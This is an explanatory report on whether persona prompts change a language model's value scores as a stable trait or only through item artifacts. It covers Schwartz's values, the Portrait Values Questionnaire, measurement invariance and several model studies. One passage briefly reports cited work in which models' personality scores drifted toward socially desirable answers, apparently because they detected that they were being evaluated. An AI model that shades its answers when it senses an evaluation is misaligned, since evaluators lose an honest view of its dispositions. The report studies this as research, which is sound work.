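# Are value shifts from persona prompts stable traits or item artifacts?

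## Persona prompts, value questionnaires and the question of what changed

A persona prompt is an instruction for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer or act as a described person or type of person. A model asked to be a soldier or a nun answers questions about values differently than it otherwise would. A value shift is the difference between a model's value scores with and without a persona prompt, or between its scores under two personas. The persona may have changed one underlying disposition, which then shows up wherever that value matters, or it may have changed the answers to some questions on one test and little else.

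*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes persona prompting as conditioning a model on demographic, attitudinal or behavioural characteristics. Here are two invented examples, the first demographic:

> Answer as a 61-year-old woman who keeps the books for a small-town hardware shop and enjoys gardening.

> Answer as a person who puts safety and order above everything else.

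The first prompt gives a few biographical details, and the model has to guess the person's values from them. The second names a value, which nearly gives away the answer to any question about safety. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) used both types. They built demographic personas from a random age, gender, occupation and hobby, and value personas from phrases such as "obeying all rules and laws". They took those phrases from a different questionnaire than the one they gave the models, so that the prompt would name the value without repeating the test. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses more detailed personas. Each prompt contains a real person's answers to one questionnaire, and the model has to fill in other questionnaires as that person.

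Persona prompting is easy to confuse with two similar techniques. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three. Telling a model that its user is a 20-year-old American woman is personalization. Asking it to predict what such a woman would answer is forecasting. Asking it to answer as if it were her is persona prompting.

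### Schwartz's ten values

To measure a value shift, researchers need a list of values, and many take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A preference that appears only on a questionnaire does not apply across situations, so it is not a value in Schwartz's sense, whether a person or a model gave the answers.

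The theory has ten basic values. The right-hand column below paraphrases one item for each value from the 21-item version of the questionnaire documented by GESIS, a German social science institute.

| Value | Goal | A person who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | wants to be rich and own expensive things |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | wants people to admire what he or she does |
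| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | likes a good time |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | looks for adventure and takes risks |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | likes to make his or her own decisions |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | wants equal treatment for everyone |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | wants to help the people nearby |
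| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | follows the customs of family or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | thinks people should obey rules even unobserved |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | avoids anything dangerous |

The theory arranges the ten values in a circle, in the order of the table's rows, so security in the last row is next to power in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both. For example, a person who pursues success usually gains standing over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, and seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarize the arrangement. One contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other contrasts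 openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful. A later version of the theory divides it into 19, splitting security, for instance, into personal and societal security. Some studies of language models use the ten values and some use the 19.

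The circle is useful for studying personas because it shows how the values are related. Among people, a variable that correlates with one value tends to correlate with its neighbours too, and less so with values farther around the circle. A persona that raises security should therefore raise neighbouring conformity more than self-direction, which is on the opposite side.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

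The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read short descriptions of people, like those in the table, and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Schwartz developed it partly for children and for people whose schooling had not trained them to rate abstractions such as "equality". Respondents never have to state their values, because the researcher infers them from the ratings. It is unclear whether this indirect approach works with a language model, whose training text probably included a good deal of psychology. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for profiling the values of language models, warns that recognizing a value is not the same as preferring it.

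The PVQ comes in several lengths. The original has 40 items, with three to six for each value. The European Social Survey used a 21-item version for its first eleven rounds, with three items for universalism and two for every other value. The revised form, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 narrower values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version, which has 20 items and replaced the survey's 21-item scale starting with Round 12 (2025–26). It uses a single gender-neutral wording, and nearly every item is one sentence instead of two.

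The answer scale has six points, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Some versions number the points in reverse, so researchers flip those ratings to make 6 mean "very much like me". A value's score is the average of the ratings on its items. Someone who gives the two security items a 5 and a 6 scores 5.5 on security.

Researchers then often centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating over the whole questionnaire. Suppose two respondents both score 5.5 on security, but the first averages 4.2 over all 21 items and the second averages 5.4. Their centred scores are 1.3 and 0.1. Security is a priority for the first respondent, while the second gives high ratings in general. GESIS recommends centring for comparisons of value priorities, both to correct for such rating habits and because attitudes and behaviour depend on the relative importance of opposing values.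 Schwartz describes a laboratory game that supports the second reason. Students divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner, and 87% of those who rated benevolence high and power low chose the cooperative split. For every other combination of the two values, the figure was between 35% and 43%.

Borg and Bardi (2016) criticise centring in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, arguing that a person's average rating can carry meaning, since someone who rates every value as important may be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. If a persona had strong convictions about everything, centring would remove that feature from its scores.

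Centring can also make a value appear to shift when no answer about it has changed. If a persona raises both security items by three points and leaves the other 19 answers untouched, the respondent's overall average rises by 6/21, or about 0.29, so the centred score of every other value falls by the same amount. The persona then appears to care less about adventure, independence and pleasure. Identifying which items moved requires looking at the raw ratings as well.

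Several key studies measure personality instead of values, using questionnaires for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits are broad tendencies in how people behave and feel, whereas Schwartz's values concern what people find important, so a person can value creativity without being creative. Some studies measure both. For example, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses the 40-item PVQ and a standard Big Five inventory.

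### Two readings of the same shift

An item is one question or statement in a test. A construct is what the test's designers want a set of items to measure, such as security. Psychologists usually assume that a latent trait, a quantity nobody can observe directly, causes the answers to all of a construct's items. On this view, a person with a high level of the security trait agrees with the security items because of that level, and would also agree with new ones.

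The distinction between item and construct matters in practice even when only people answer. The old conformity item on rules was about doing what one is told and following rules when no one is watching, while the new one is about never violating rules or regulations. Both are supposed to measure the same value, but Sommer and colleagues warn that researchers cannot directly compare scores from the old and new scales.

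A persona prompt that raises a model's security score may have changed the model's level on a single latent trait, which then changed its answers to the separate items. In that case the shift is a stable trait, and it should also appear with differently worded items, in other answer formats, and in situations where nobody mentions security. The shift is an item artifact if the prompt instead changed particular answers for reasons specific to those items or to the test format, without changing the latent trait. For example, a word in the prompt may match a word in an item, or the persona may come with a stereotyped opinion on one topic.

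*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who give psychological tests to language models generally assume the answers reflect the persona and the meaning of the item. The answers could instead reflect the wording of the instructions or the symbols that label the answer options.

The average score is not enough to distinguish between the two readings, because it doesn't show which items changed. The 21-item PVQ has two security items, one about living in secure surroundings and the other about a strong state that protects its citizens. Suppose a model without a persona rates both at 3. Under one persona, it rates both at 4. Under another, perhaps a retired army officer, it still rates the first at 3 but rates the second at 5. The security score rises from 3 to 4 in both cases, but the officer's shift comes entirely from the item about the state.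 That shift might reflect a view about governments and armies rather than a wider concern for safety.

Examining each item separately is necessary but not enough. The two security items share the word "safety", so a persona prompt that mentions safety could raise both scores through that word alone, and the result would look just like a trait. Wording that reveals the construct is a construct cue, and ruling out its effect requires items or scenarios without it.

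Perfect agreement between items is too strict a standard, because people do not show it either. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items for a value agree, normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of items and the correlations among them. Schwartz reports average alphas across the ten values of .57 for the 21-item version, .64 for the 40-item version and .77 for the PVQ-RR. Averages can also mislead in studies of people. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes how earlier work on the 21-item version failed to show that its items function alike across countries, which left comparisons of national averages in doubt.

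A real shift may also combine a modest general change with large changes on a few items. So the practical question is usually how much of the shift carries over, and to what.

In this report, a stable trait is a response tendency that appears across items, formats and scenarios. The term implies nothing about inner experience, and a stable trait need not be permanent, since a persona's effect may well vanish when the prompt is removed. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince make a similar distinction. They worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and regard the value profiles they produced as simulations under particular prompts, not as evidence of stable motives inside the model.

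### Who relies on the answer

Whether persona prompts produce stable value shifts matters to researchers who simulate survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls persona and demographic prompting the dominant way to construct synthetic users, in marketing and consumer research as well as in political surveys. Simulated results have also reached the news, sometimes by accident. According to the New Statesman (2026), a statistic about trust in doctors and nurses in an Axios article came from Aaru, a start-up that polls AI-generated personas. The polling company Gallup is checking simulated respondents, developed with the company Simile, against the answers of its own panel. Synthetic respondents can also influence the models themselves, because personas increasingly supply the preferences and judgments that developers use in training, as *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture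 Human Personality?* (2026) notes.

A pollster can tolerate item artifacts when every question already has human answers for comparison. But simulated respondents are attractive because they can answer questions no one has yet put to people, and the pollster then relies on transfer, the reappearance of the persona's effect in new material. Whether the persona resembles real people is a separate issue, since a coherent persona can still be a caricature. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

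Developers of agents, which are models that plan and take actions, depend more heavily on transfer. A developer may want to give an agent a character, such as a cautious one for handling a company's accounts. Hyland and colleagues suggest that value personas may help configure such agents, but their evidence comes from the PVQ-RR, and they leave open whether the profiles persist in more realistic settings. An agent handling accounts doesn't answer PVQ items, so if the persona's caution consists only of a few higher questionnaire ratings, it is of no use to the developer.

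The third group is evaluators, who report what a model's values are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts a model's answers to World Values Survey questions into ten scores, one for each Schwartz value, with a separate set for each context in which the model answers. A "benevolence" score is a fair summary if the answers to the items behind it rise and fall together. If a persona changes the answers to only two of those items, the score still changes, and readers will take this for a change in benevolence.

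## What a stable trait predicts and what an item artifact predicts

If a persona prompt raises one latent trait, it should move every item that depends on that trait, and move the most dependent items furthest. There is no reason to expect this pattern from an item artifact. Psychologists have long looked for the pattern when comparing groups of people, such as men and women or the citizens of two countries, and the same mathematics works when the groups are persona conditions.

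### The factor model

The usual starting point is the factor model, an equation for the answer to one item:

> answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is zero. The loading is how many scale points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, including chance. Each item has its own intercept and loading, but the same trait level enters a respondent's equations for all the items.

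*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which argues against giving human tests to language models, describes the loading as the trait's signal in the answers. In its example, a personality item about being inventive had a standardized loading of .60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, so the trait accounted for 36% (.60²) of the variation in answers.

Now take four invented security items on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a persona, each one averages 3.0.

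| Item | Loading | No persona | Trait rises by one unit | Artifact in item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 3.0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Both personas have a security score of 3.75, but dividing each item's shift by its loading distinguishes them, because it gives the change in the trait that the item implies. For the persona whose trait has risen, all four items imply a change of 1. For the persona with the artifact, item 1 implies a change of 3 and the others imply no change, so no single change in the trait fits all four items. The least-squares estimate is a rise of about 1.27, which predicts a score of 4.3 on item 1, where the actual score is 6.0, and scores between 3.8 and 4.0 on the other three, where the actual scores are 3.0.

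A persona that made the model give higher ratings would be harder to distinguish from a trait shift. If it added 0.75 to every item, the average would again be 3.75, and the implied trait changes would run from 0.75 to 1.25. This is close to the trait pattern, and with four equal loadings it would match exactly. Reverse-keyed items help distinguish the two, because agreeing with them lowers the score.

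### Meredith's definition

The factor model is one way to make a more general idea testable. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the definition that most later work uses, and credits it to Mellenbergh:

> F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

F is the distribution of the answers X, meaning the probability of each possible rating. The left side is the distribution for respondents with a given trait level in a given group. The right side is the distribution for everyone with that trait level. If the two sides match for every level and every group, the test is measurement invariant. A respondent's group then adds no information about their answers once their trait level is known.

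When the group is a persona condition, the prompt may change the answers by any amount, provided it does so only by changing the trait. The retired officer from the previous section violates this requirement because he rates the item about a strong state higher than another respondent with the same concern for security would.

Invariance depends on how the respondents are grouped. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but no longer invariant once the analyst also divides them by age. So a questionnaire that works the same way for soldier and nun personas may work differently for banker and nurse personas.

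### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe the trait, so analysts test Meredith's definition indirectly, by checking the parts of the factor model in a fixed order.

Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in both conditions. Meredith adds that the corresponding loadings must have the same sign. Under one persona, the security items might split into two unrelated clusters, or the answers to all ten values might merge into a single dimension of general enthusiasm. The persona would then have no single security trait to raise, so a difference in security scores would have no clear meaning.

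Metric invariance, also called weak invariance, also requires equal loadings across conditions. It fails if an item reflects the trait more strongly in one condition than in the other. For example, answers to the item about a strong state might track concern for security closely for soldier personas but hardly at all for nun personas. A one-unit change in the trait would then change the answers by different amounts in the two conditions, so a researcher could not compare the sizes of differences across them.

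Metric invariance can also fail because responses reach the top of the scale. On the six-point scale of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, an item averages 6.0 only if every respondent chose the top rating. The item's ratings then don't vary, so it can't have a positive loading. A forcefully worded persona could cause this failure even if it had changed a real trait.

Scalar invariance, or strong invariance, also requires equal intercepts, and it is the level that matters most for value shifts. Meredith shows that if it holds, every difference between the groups' average answers comes from a difference in the trait, so each item's shift equals its loading times the change in the trait. If an item's intercept changes, respondents with the same trait level answer that item differently in the two conditions. Psychologists call this differential item functioning when they examine items one by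 one. In the four-item example, the artifact is a three-point rise in the intercept of item 1.

A changed intercept may still reflect a real difference, though. Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, and the common factors could not account for a sex difference on a test of general information. He is almost certain that it arose because the men were more highly educated, which is a real difference but not one in the ability the factors describe. The officer's jump on the strong-state item may likewise come from his politics. If the analyst added several more items about governments and armies, the jump might prove to reflect a separate factor. Scalar failure shows that the shift is not purely a shift in security, but it does not identify what else changed.

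Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. It fails if answers scatter more widely around the expected value in one condition, for instance because a long biography determines more of the answers than a short one. Extra scatter doesn't bias an average, so strict invariance matters less for deciding whether an average shift reflects a trait. It matters a great deal in hiring, where two equally able applicants should have the same chance of being hired, and Meredith considers it essential for practical uses of tests.

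In *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) agree with him that all four levels are necessary. They also cite a review of applied psychology studies that tested for invariance, in which 99% of the studies examined the loadings and only 12% examined the intercepts. A persona study that tested only the loadings would skip the comparison of intercepts, which is the one most likely to expose an artifact.

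### How analysts test the levels

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. "Confirmatory" means that the analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor. The analyst first fits a model with the same pattern in both groups but lets the loadings, intercepts and error variances differ. The analyst then makes these equal across the groups one set at a time, in that order, keeping the earlier constraints. No constraint can improve the model's fit to the data, but if one makes it much worse, that level of invariance has failed.

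The analysis has to include the average answers as well as the correlations between items, as Meredith insists. Adding three points to everyone's answer on item 1 does not change its correlations with other items, so an analysis of correlations alone would not detect the artifact in the table.

The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square statistic. It equals the model's misfit multiplied by one less than the sample size, so in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is statistically significant. This is especially a problem with language models, because a researcher can easily generate thousands of extra questionnaires. Many analysts therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with a baseline in which the items are uncorrelated and has a best possible value of 1. Wu and colleagues accept the stricter model if the CFI drops by no more than .01, a rule that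 Cheung and Rensvold derived from simulations in 2002.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) has a worked case, comparing men and women in survey data that a language model simulated:

| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | CFI | Drop in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 (520) | .954 | |
| Equal loadings | 1151.36 (539) | .953 | .001 |
| Equal intercepts | 1423.97 (558) | .932 | .021 |
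| Equal error variances | 1455.27 (583) | .931 | .001 |

The two measures give different answers on whether the loadings are equal for the simulated men and women. Constraining the loadings to be equal raises chi-square by 36.87 for 19 degrees of freedom, which is significant at the 1% level, but barely changes the CFI. Both measures reject equal intercepts. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports "limited evidence for scalar invariance" and still counts its invariance hypothesis as supported. By the usual rule, scalar invariance failed, which means some items separate the simulated men from the simulated women by more or less than the trait can explain.

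The .01 rule is itself questionable. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter limit of .002 performed well in their simulations. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues against any fixed limit, because the normal size of the drop depends on the model and the data. It proposes simulating a separate limit for each analysis. According to *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, limits derived from continuous data often work poorly when respondents choose among a few ordered options, as they do on almost every values questionnaire.

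Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, makes the more basic complaint that researchers often don't properly test the configural model, which is the starting point for all the later tests. In the simulated survey, for example, the configural model had an RMSEA, another common measure of misfit, of .083, while Wu and colleagues recommend at most .05 at that stage. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran no multi-group analysis because none of their data from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 fitted a human personality model acceptably.

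*Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a Set of Items* (Braeken and van Laar, 2026) points out that even a sound test of overall fit gives only a yes or no for the whole set of items. It doesn't measure how far each item departs from equivalence. Finding the responsible item is also harder than the four-item example suggests, because a latent trait has no natural zero or unit and the analyst has to fix both by convention. If the analyst ties the scale to item 1, the artifact looks like a three-unit rise in the trait, combined with a persona effect that lowers the other items by 2.4, 1.8 and 1.8 points. This explanation fits the data equally well. To choose between the two explanations, the analyst needs anchor items that are free of such distortions.

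Human survey data often fail these tests too. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed responses to a 12-item measure of trust in scientists from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar and strict invariance did not. When they used a method that allows for non-invariance, 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed rank, but typically by only three places, and the overall order stayed nearly the same. According to Yang and Ma, survey researchers still debate whether comparisons need invariance at all.

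*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) uses such failures to argue that factor fit and invariance are "trivial and irrelevant" as signs of how well a model simulates personality. A simulation should hardly be required to meet a standard that real populations fail when compared with each other. This is a fair objection to using invariance as a score for human likeness, but it is weaker when both groups come from the same model and differ only in the persona prompt. That comparison tests whether a single change explains the shifts in all the items, which doesn't require the model's loadings to resemble human ones. The human results do suggest checking how large a failure is, and how much it alters the conclusion, before treating it as decisive.

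### What counts as a respondent?

All of this assumes a population of respondents who differ from one another. A loading is the covariance between the answer and the trait, divided by the variance of the trait, so it is undefined if the trait doesn't vary. Meredith calls the concept of a suitable parent population "slippery at best" even for people. With a language model, the analyst has to invent the population, and the choice changes what the loadings mean.

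Sühr and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) the same 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, without a persona and at temperature 1, which adds some randomness to the model's word choice. They had to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. The item about being inventive had a loading of .25 on open-mindedness, against .60 in people, so the trait accounted for only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to that item. They conclude that the item can't measure a language model's personality.

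The weak loadings count less against a stable trait than they seem to, because nothing in this design made one run more open-minded than another. The variation came from random sampling of the model's words, which by itself gives no reason for a slightly high answer on one item to go with a slightly high answer on the next. We would therefore expect weak loadings even if the model's average answers were perfectly coherent. However, each run kept its earlier answers in the prompt, so a chance answer early on could shift later ones in the same direction and create correlations unrelated to any trait.

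The same problem would spoil a persona study that ran a cautious persona 100 times and a neutral prompt 100 times. It would have two respondents measured 100 times each, not 200 respondents. The average shift could be very precise while the loadings reflected only noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe a related choice between treating each respondent's trait level as a fixed unknown to estimate and treating the levels as random draws from a population. Repeated runs are good for estimating one respondent's level, but they don't add respondents from the population.

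Another option is to treat each biography as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues (2023) did this because, without a persona, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1. They used 100 short descriptions, such as one of a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga every day. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* uses the answer records of 272 real people in place of biographies, and *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) chose persona prompts to make responses as varied as possible. Biographies let the trait vary, but the analyst's choice of biographies affects how much. A set of daredevils and worriers will produce strong correlations among security items, while a set of people who differ mainly in their hobbies may produce almost none.

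Paraphrases of a prompt can also supply variation, as in the study by Schwager and colleagues, who wrote five versions of each part of their prompts. The loadings would then describe which items react together to a change of wording, which is nearly the opposite of what a trait researcher wants to know. A study can also treat each model as one respondent, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does. Twenty-five is a small sample for a factor analysis, and the models are not independent. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, and developers built many of these from a handful of pretrained ones.

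For testing whether a persona changes a trait, biographies seem the best of these choices, if the researcher keeps them separate from the persona under study. For example, a model could answer the questionnaire twice under each of 300 varied biographies, once with the biography as it stands and once with an added sentence about putting safety and order above everything else. The differences among the biographies give the loadings, and the change after adding the sentence gives the shift. If the sentence changes a trait, it should most shift the items that best separate cautious from reckless biographies, though this prediction could turn out wrong. Because the same biographies appear in both conditions, the analysis needs a factor model for repeated measurements.

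The researcher should not pool all 600 questionnaires in one analysis without marking the condition. When Meredith combined the men and women in his data, a fourth factor appeared that made no sense unless one knew it represented sex differences. A persona could create a factor in the same way. If a word in the added sentence raised the answers to two items, those items would correlate across the pooled questionnaires and appear to share a trait.

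### Why passing is not enough

Suppose a researcher does all this well and the persona passes at every level. A simple program would pass too. It rates how strongly each item concerns security, from 0 to 1, and estimates from the prompt how cautious the described person is likely to be. Then it multiplies the two numbers and adds the result, with a little noise, to a standard answer of 3.0. For the four items in the table, its ratings are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If the persona sentence raises the expected caution by one unit, the answers before noise become 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.6.

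The results match the trait pattern because the program uses the same item ratings for every biography. Those ratings become the loadings and also determine the persona's shift, so the shift has to follow the loadings. All four levels of invariance hold, and they would hold even if the program did nothing except fill in questionnaires.

The program does have a latent trait in the mathematical sense, namely its estimate of how much caution the prompt calls for. That single quantity causes all the answers, and factor analysis can detect nothing more than such a quantity. Wu and colleagues distinguish the latent variable, which an analyst computes from the answers, from the construct, which gets its meaning from a theory about how it relates to other things. Concern for security is supposed to affect what someone does when money or safety is at stake, but knowing which questionnaire answers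 a cautious person would give need not affect anything else.

A language model could easily work like this program, because it can probably identify which value most items on a questionnaire measure. Other common causes could also move many items together. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites 2024 work in which language models' personality scores moved by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end as the models answered more items, apparently because they could detect that they were being evaluated.

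The trait interpretation requires at least approximate invariance within one questionnaire, but that invariance isn't enough to establish it. If scalar invariance clearly fails, that is evidence against the claim that the persona changed one trait and nothing else. Even when it holds, the model may have recognized the construct in every item and adjusted its answers in proportion. Distinguishing this from a trait change requires material in which the construct is harder to recognize, such as a request, with no mention of caution or security, to approve an unusual payment from a company's account.

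## Do prompted personas answer surveys with a human structure?

A persona's answers should at least be consistent within a questionnaire before anyone looks for the persona's effect outside it. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing the correlations between answers given under persona prompts with those in human data. Personas built around Schwartz's values have matched the human correlations well, but personas meant to imitate particular real people have done much worse.

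### A circle from one phrase

Rozen and colleagues gave the 57 items of the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B), all models from 2024 or earlier. Each model filled in the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The second used the demographic details and the third, which the researchers call the Value Anchor, used the value phrases, both described in the first section. The fourth told the model to answer as someone with a certain title and surname, and the fifth as a character it had invented in two or three sentences. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

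The average importance of the values was easy to reproduce. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the 19 values much as people do, with rank correlations above .8, and power came at or near the bottom. The relations between the values were harder. To compare these, the researchers correlated every pair of values and drew a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. Human answers give roughly a circle, in the order the theory predicts. They rotated each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible and added up the squared distances between matching points, so 0 would be a perfect match. At temperature 0.7 the results were:

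| Model | Basic | Value Anchor | Demographic | Invented character | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .88 | .22 | .74 | .22 | .28 |
| Gemini Pro | .69 | .11 | .75 | .28 | .57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .57 | .16 | .47 | .58 | .57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .44 | .10 | .22 | .40 | .44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .82 | .11 | .16 | .32 | .12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .64 | .17 | .15 | .25 | .19 |

Under the basic prompt, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers every time or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one can't treat a language model as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. With a Value Anchor, every model's answers came fairly close to the human circle.

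Their explanation is that naming one value changes the scores of all the others in an orderly way. They ordered the scores by distance around the circle from the named value, or anchor, and averaged them over all the anchors. The anchor scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the far side lowest. A sine wave fits these curves well, and they look alike in every model except Gemma 2 9B. If this pattern holds, a persona that obeys all rules would also rate tradition and security highly and adventure low.

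This is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose the 19 values are evenly spaced, and a persona anchored at angle φ gives the value at angle θ a score proportional to cos(θ − φ). If the study uses every anchor equally often, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours are about 19 degrees apart, so they correlate at .95. Values five steps apart correlate at −.08, and values nine steps apart, which are almost opposite, correlate at −.99. The circle in the pooled data therefore comes partly from how the models respond to an anchor, which is a finding, and partly from the researchers' choice to spread the anchors evenly around the circle.

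The sample also has far fewer than 300 distinct respondents. About 20 value phrases and two gendered versions of the questionnaire make about 40 different prompts, so most of the 300 questionnaires repeat a prompt already used.

### Is it circular to name the value?

For the anchored value itself, the answer is mostly yes. A model that receives the phrase "obeying all rules and laws" and then rates obedience highly has followed an instruction. Taking the phrases from a second questionnaire only partly avoids this problem, because the two questionnaires sometimes use the same words. For example, the anchor for interpersonal conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and a PVQ-RR item for that value is also about never annoying anyone.

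The prompt doesn't mention the other 18 values. A reaction to matching words would raise scores on the items about annoying people without changing scores on the items about adventure. The models also lowered values on the far side of the circle. Separate item artifacts can't easily explain this, but it could easily be explained by the model knowing which values go together, either from general knowledge of people or from the many texts about Schwartz's theory. The simple program in the previous section would do the same if the ratings in its item table followed the circle. Rozen and colleagues leave open whether the models learned these profiles in pre-training or in later fine-tuning.

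The prompts that name no value partly test whether a human-like circle depends on naming one. In GPT-4, the invented characters fitted the human circle as well as the anchors did, and in the two Gemma models the names and demographic details fitted almost as well or slightly better. So some models can produce a human-like circle without a named value. In Gemini Pro and both Llama models, a named value was nearly necessary, since every other prompt fitted at least twice as badly as the anchors.

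Even the good fits need careful interpretation, because correlations don't measure how large the differences between personas are. When GPT-4 answered as 300 combinations of title and surname, six of the 19 values had the same centred average, 0.65, apparently because the model gave nearly every name the same ratings for those values. The small differences that remained formed a fairly human pattern, even though the names barely shifted any values.

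### Values induced in both directions

Hyland and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini for both each value and its reverse. They gave it three descriptive words per persona, such as "freedom", "creativity" and "independence" for self-direction, and words with the opposite meaning for the reverse persona. Ten values in two directions, plus a neutral persona, made 21 personas, each of which answered the PVQ-RR 300 times.

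Every forward persona scored higher than the neutral one on its own value, and every reverse persona scored lower. The effects on other values are more informative. The reversed self-direction and stimulation personas answered much like the conformity, security and tradition personas, as the theory predicts. Likewise, the reversed benevolence and universalism personas resembled the power persona. A correlation matrix over all 6,300 questionnaires also matched the circle, but by the trigonometry above, pooling personas from all around the circle will produce this pattern if each persona raises scores on the values next to its own and lowers scores on the opposite ones.

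A preliminary test in the same study shows that answers can correlate without any persona. Hyland and colleagues ran a prompt with no induced value 300 times and calculated Cronbach's alpha for each of the 19 values. When all 57 items were in one prompt, 16 values reached .60, the usual minimum. When each item was in a separate prompt, every alpha lay between −.14 and .13. They take this as evidence that a model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values.

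A simpler explanation, which applies to any set of repeated runs, is that chance variation links the answers only when the model can see its earlier ones. The respectable alphas would then show that answers influence each other, not that a shared trait causes them. The fair test is to use personas that really differ and give each one every item separately, without its earlier answers in view. Hyland's team did not do this with the value personas, but a study of personality did.

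### Five traits that didn't separate

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave 100 short personas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 (70B) and had each persona answer the 60 items of the BFI-2, a standard Big Five questionnaire. In one condition each item came in a fresh prompt, and in the other the model could see its earlier answers. For GPT-4, alpha averaged .92 with the earlier answers visible and .90 without them. So when the personas differ, the persona alone can make answers to separately prompted items correlate.

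The answers still did not have the human structure. In human data, the 60 items form five blocks, one per trait, and the reverse-keyed items in each block load with the opposite sign. None of the three language models produced these blocks in any condition, and only GPT-4 partly separated the reverse-keyed items from the others. The five-factor model's CFI was at best .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2, compared with .71 for people on a similar questionnaire. Because the human figure is also well below the conventional .95, the gap between people and language models matters more here than the failure to reach that standard.

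In models fitted one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers fit almost as well as people's, with an average CFI of .78 against .79. Splitting each trait into the three facets the questionnaire's designers intended, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, raised the human fit to .90 but lowered GPT-4's to .55. The personas' answers apparently had some of the broad structure of each trait but little of the finer detail.

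The high alphas are therefore misleading, as Sühr and colleagues warn. A persona that makes every answer more flattering would raise alpha as effectively as one that changes a single trait.

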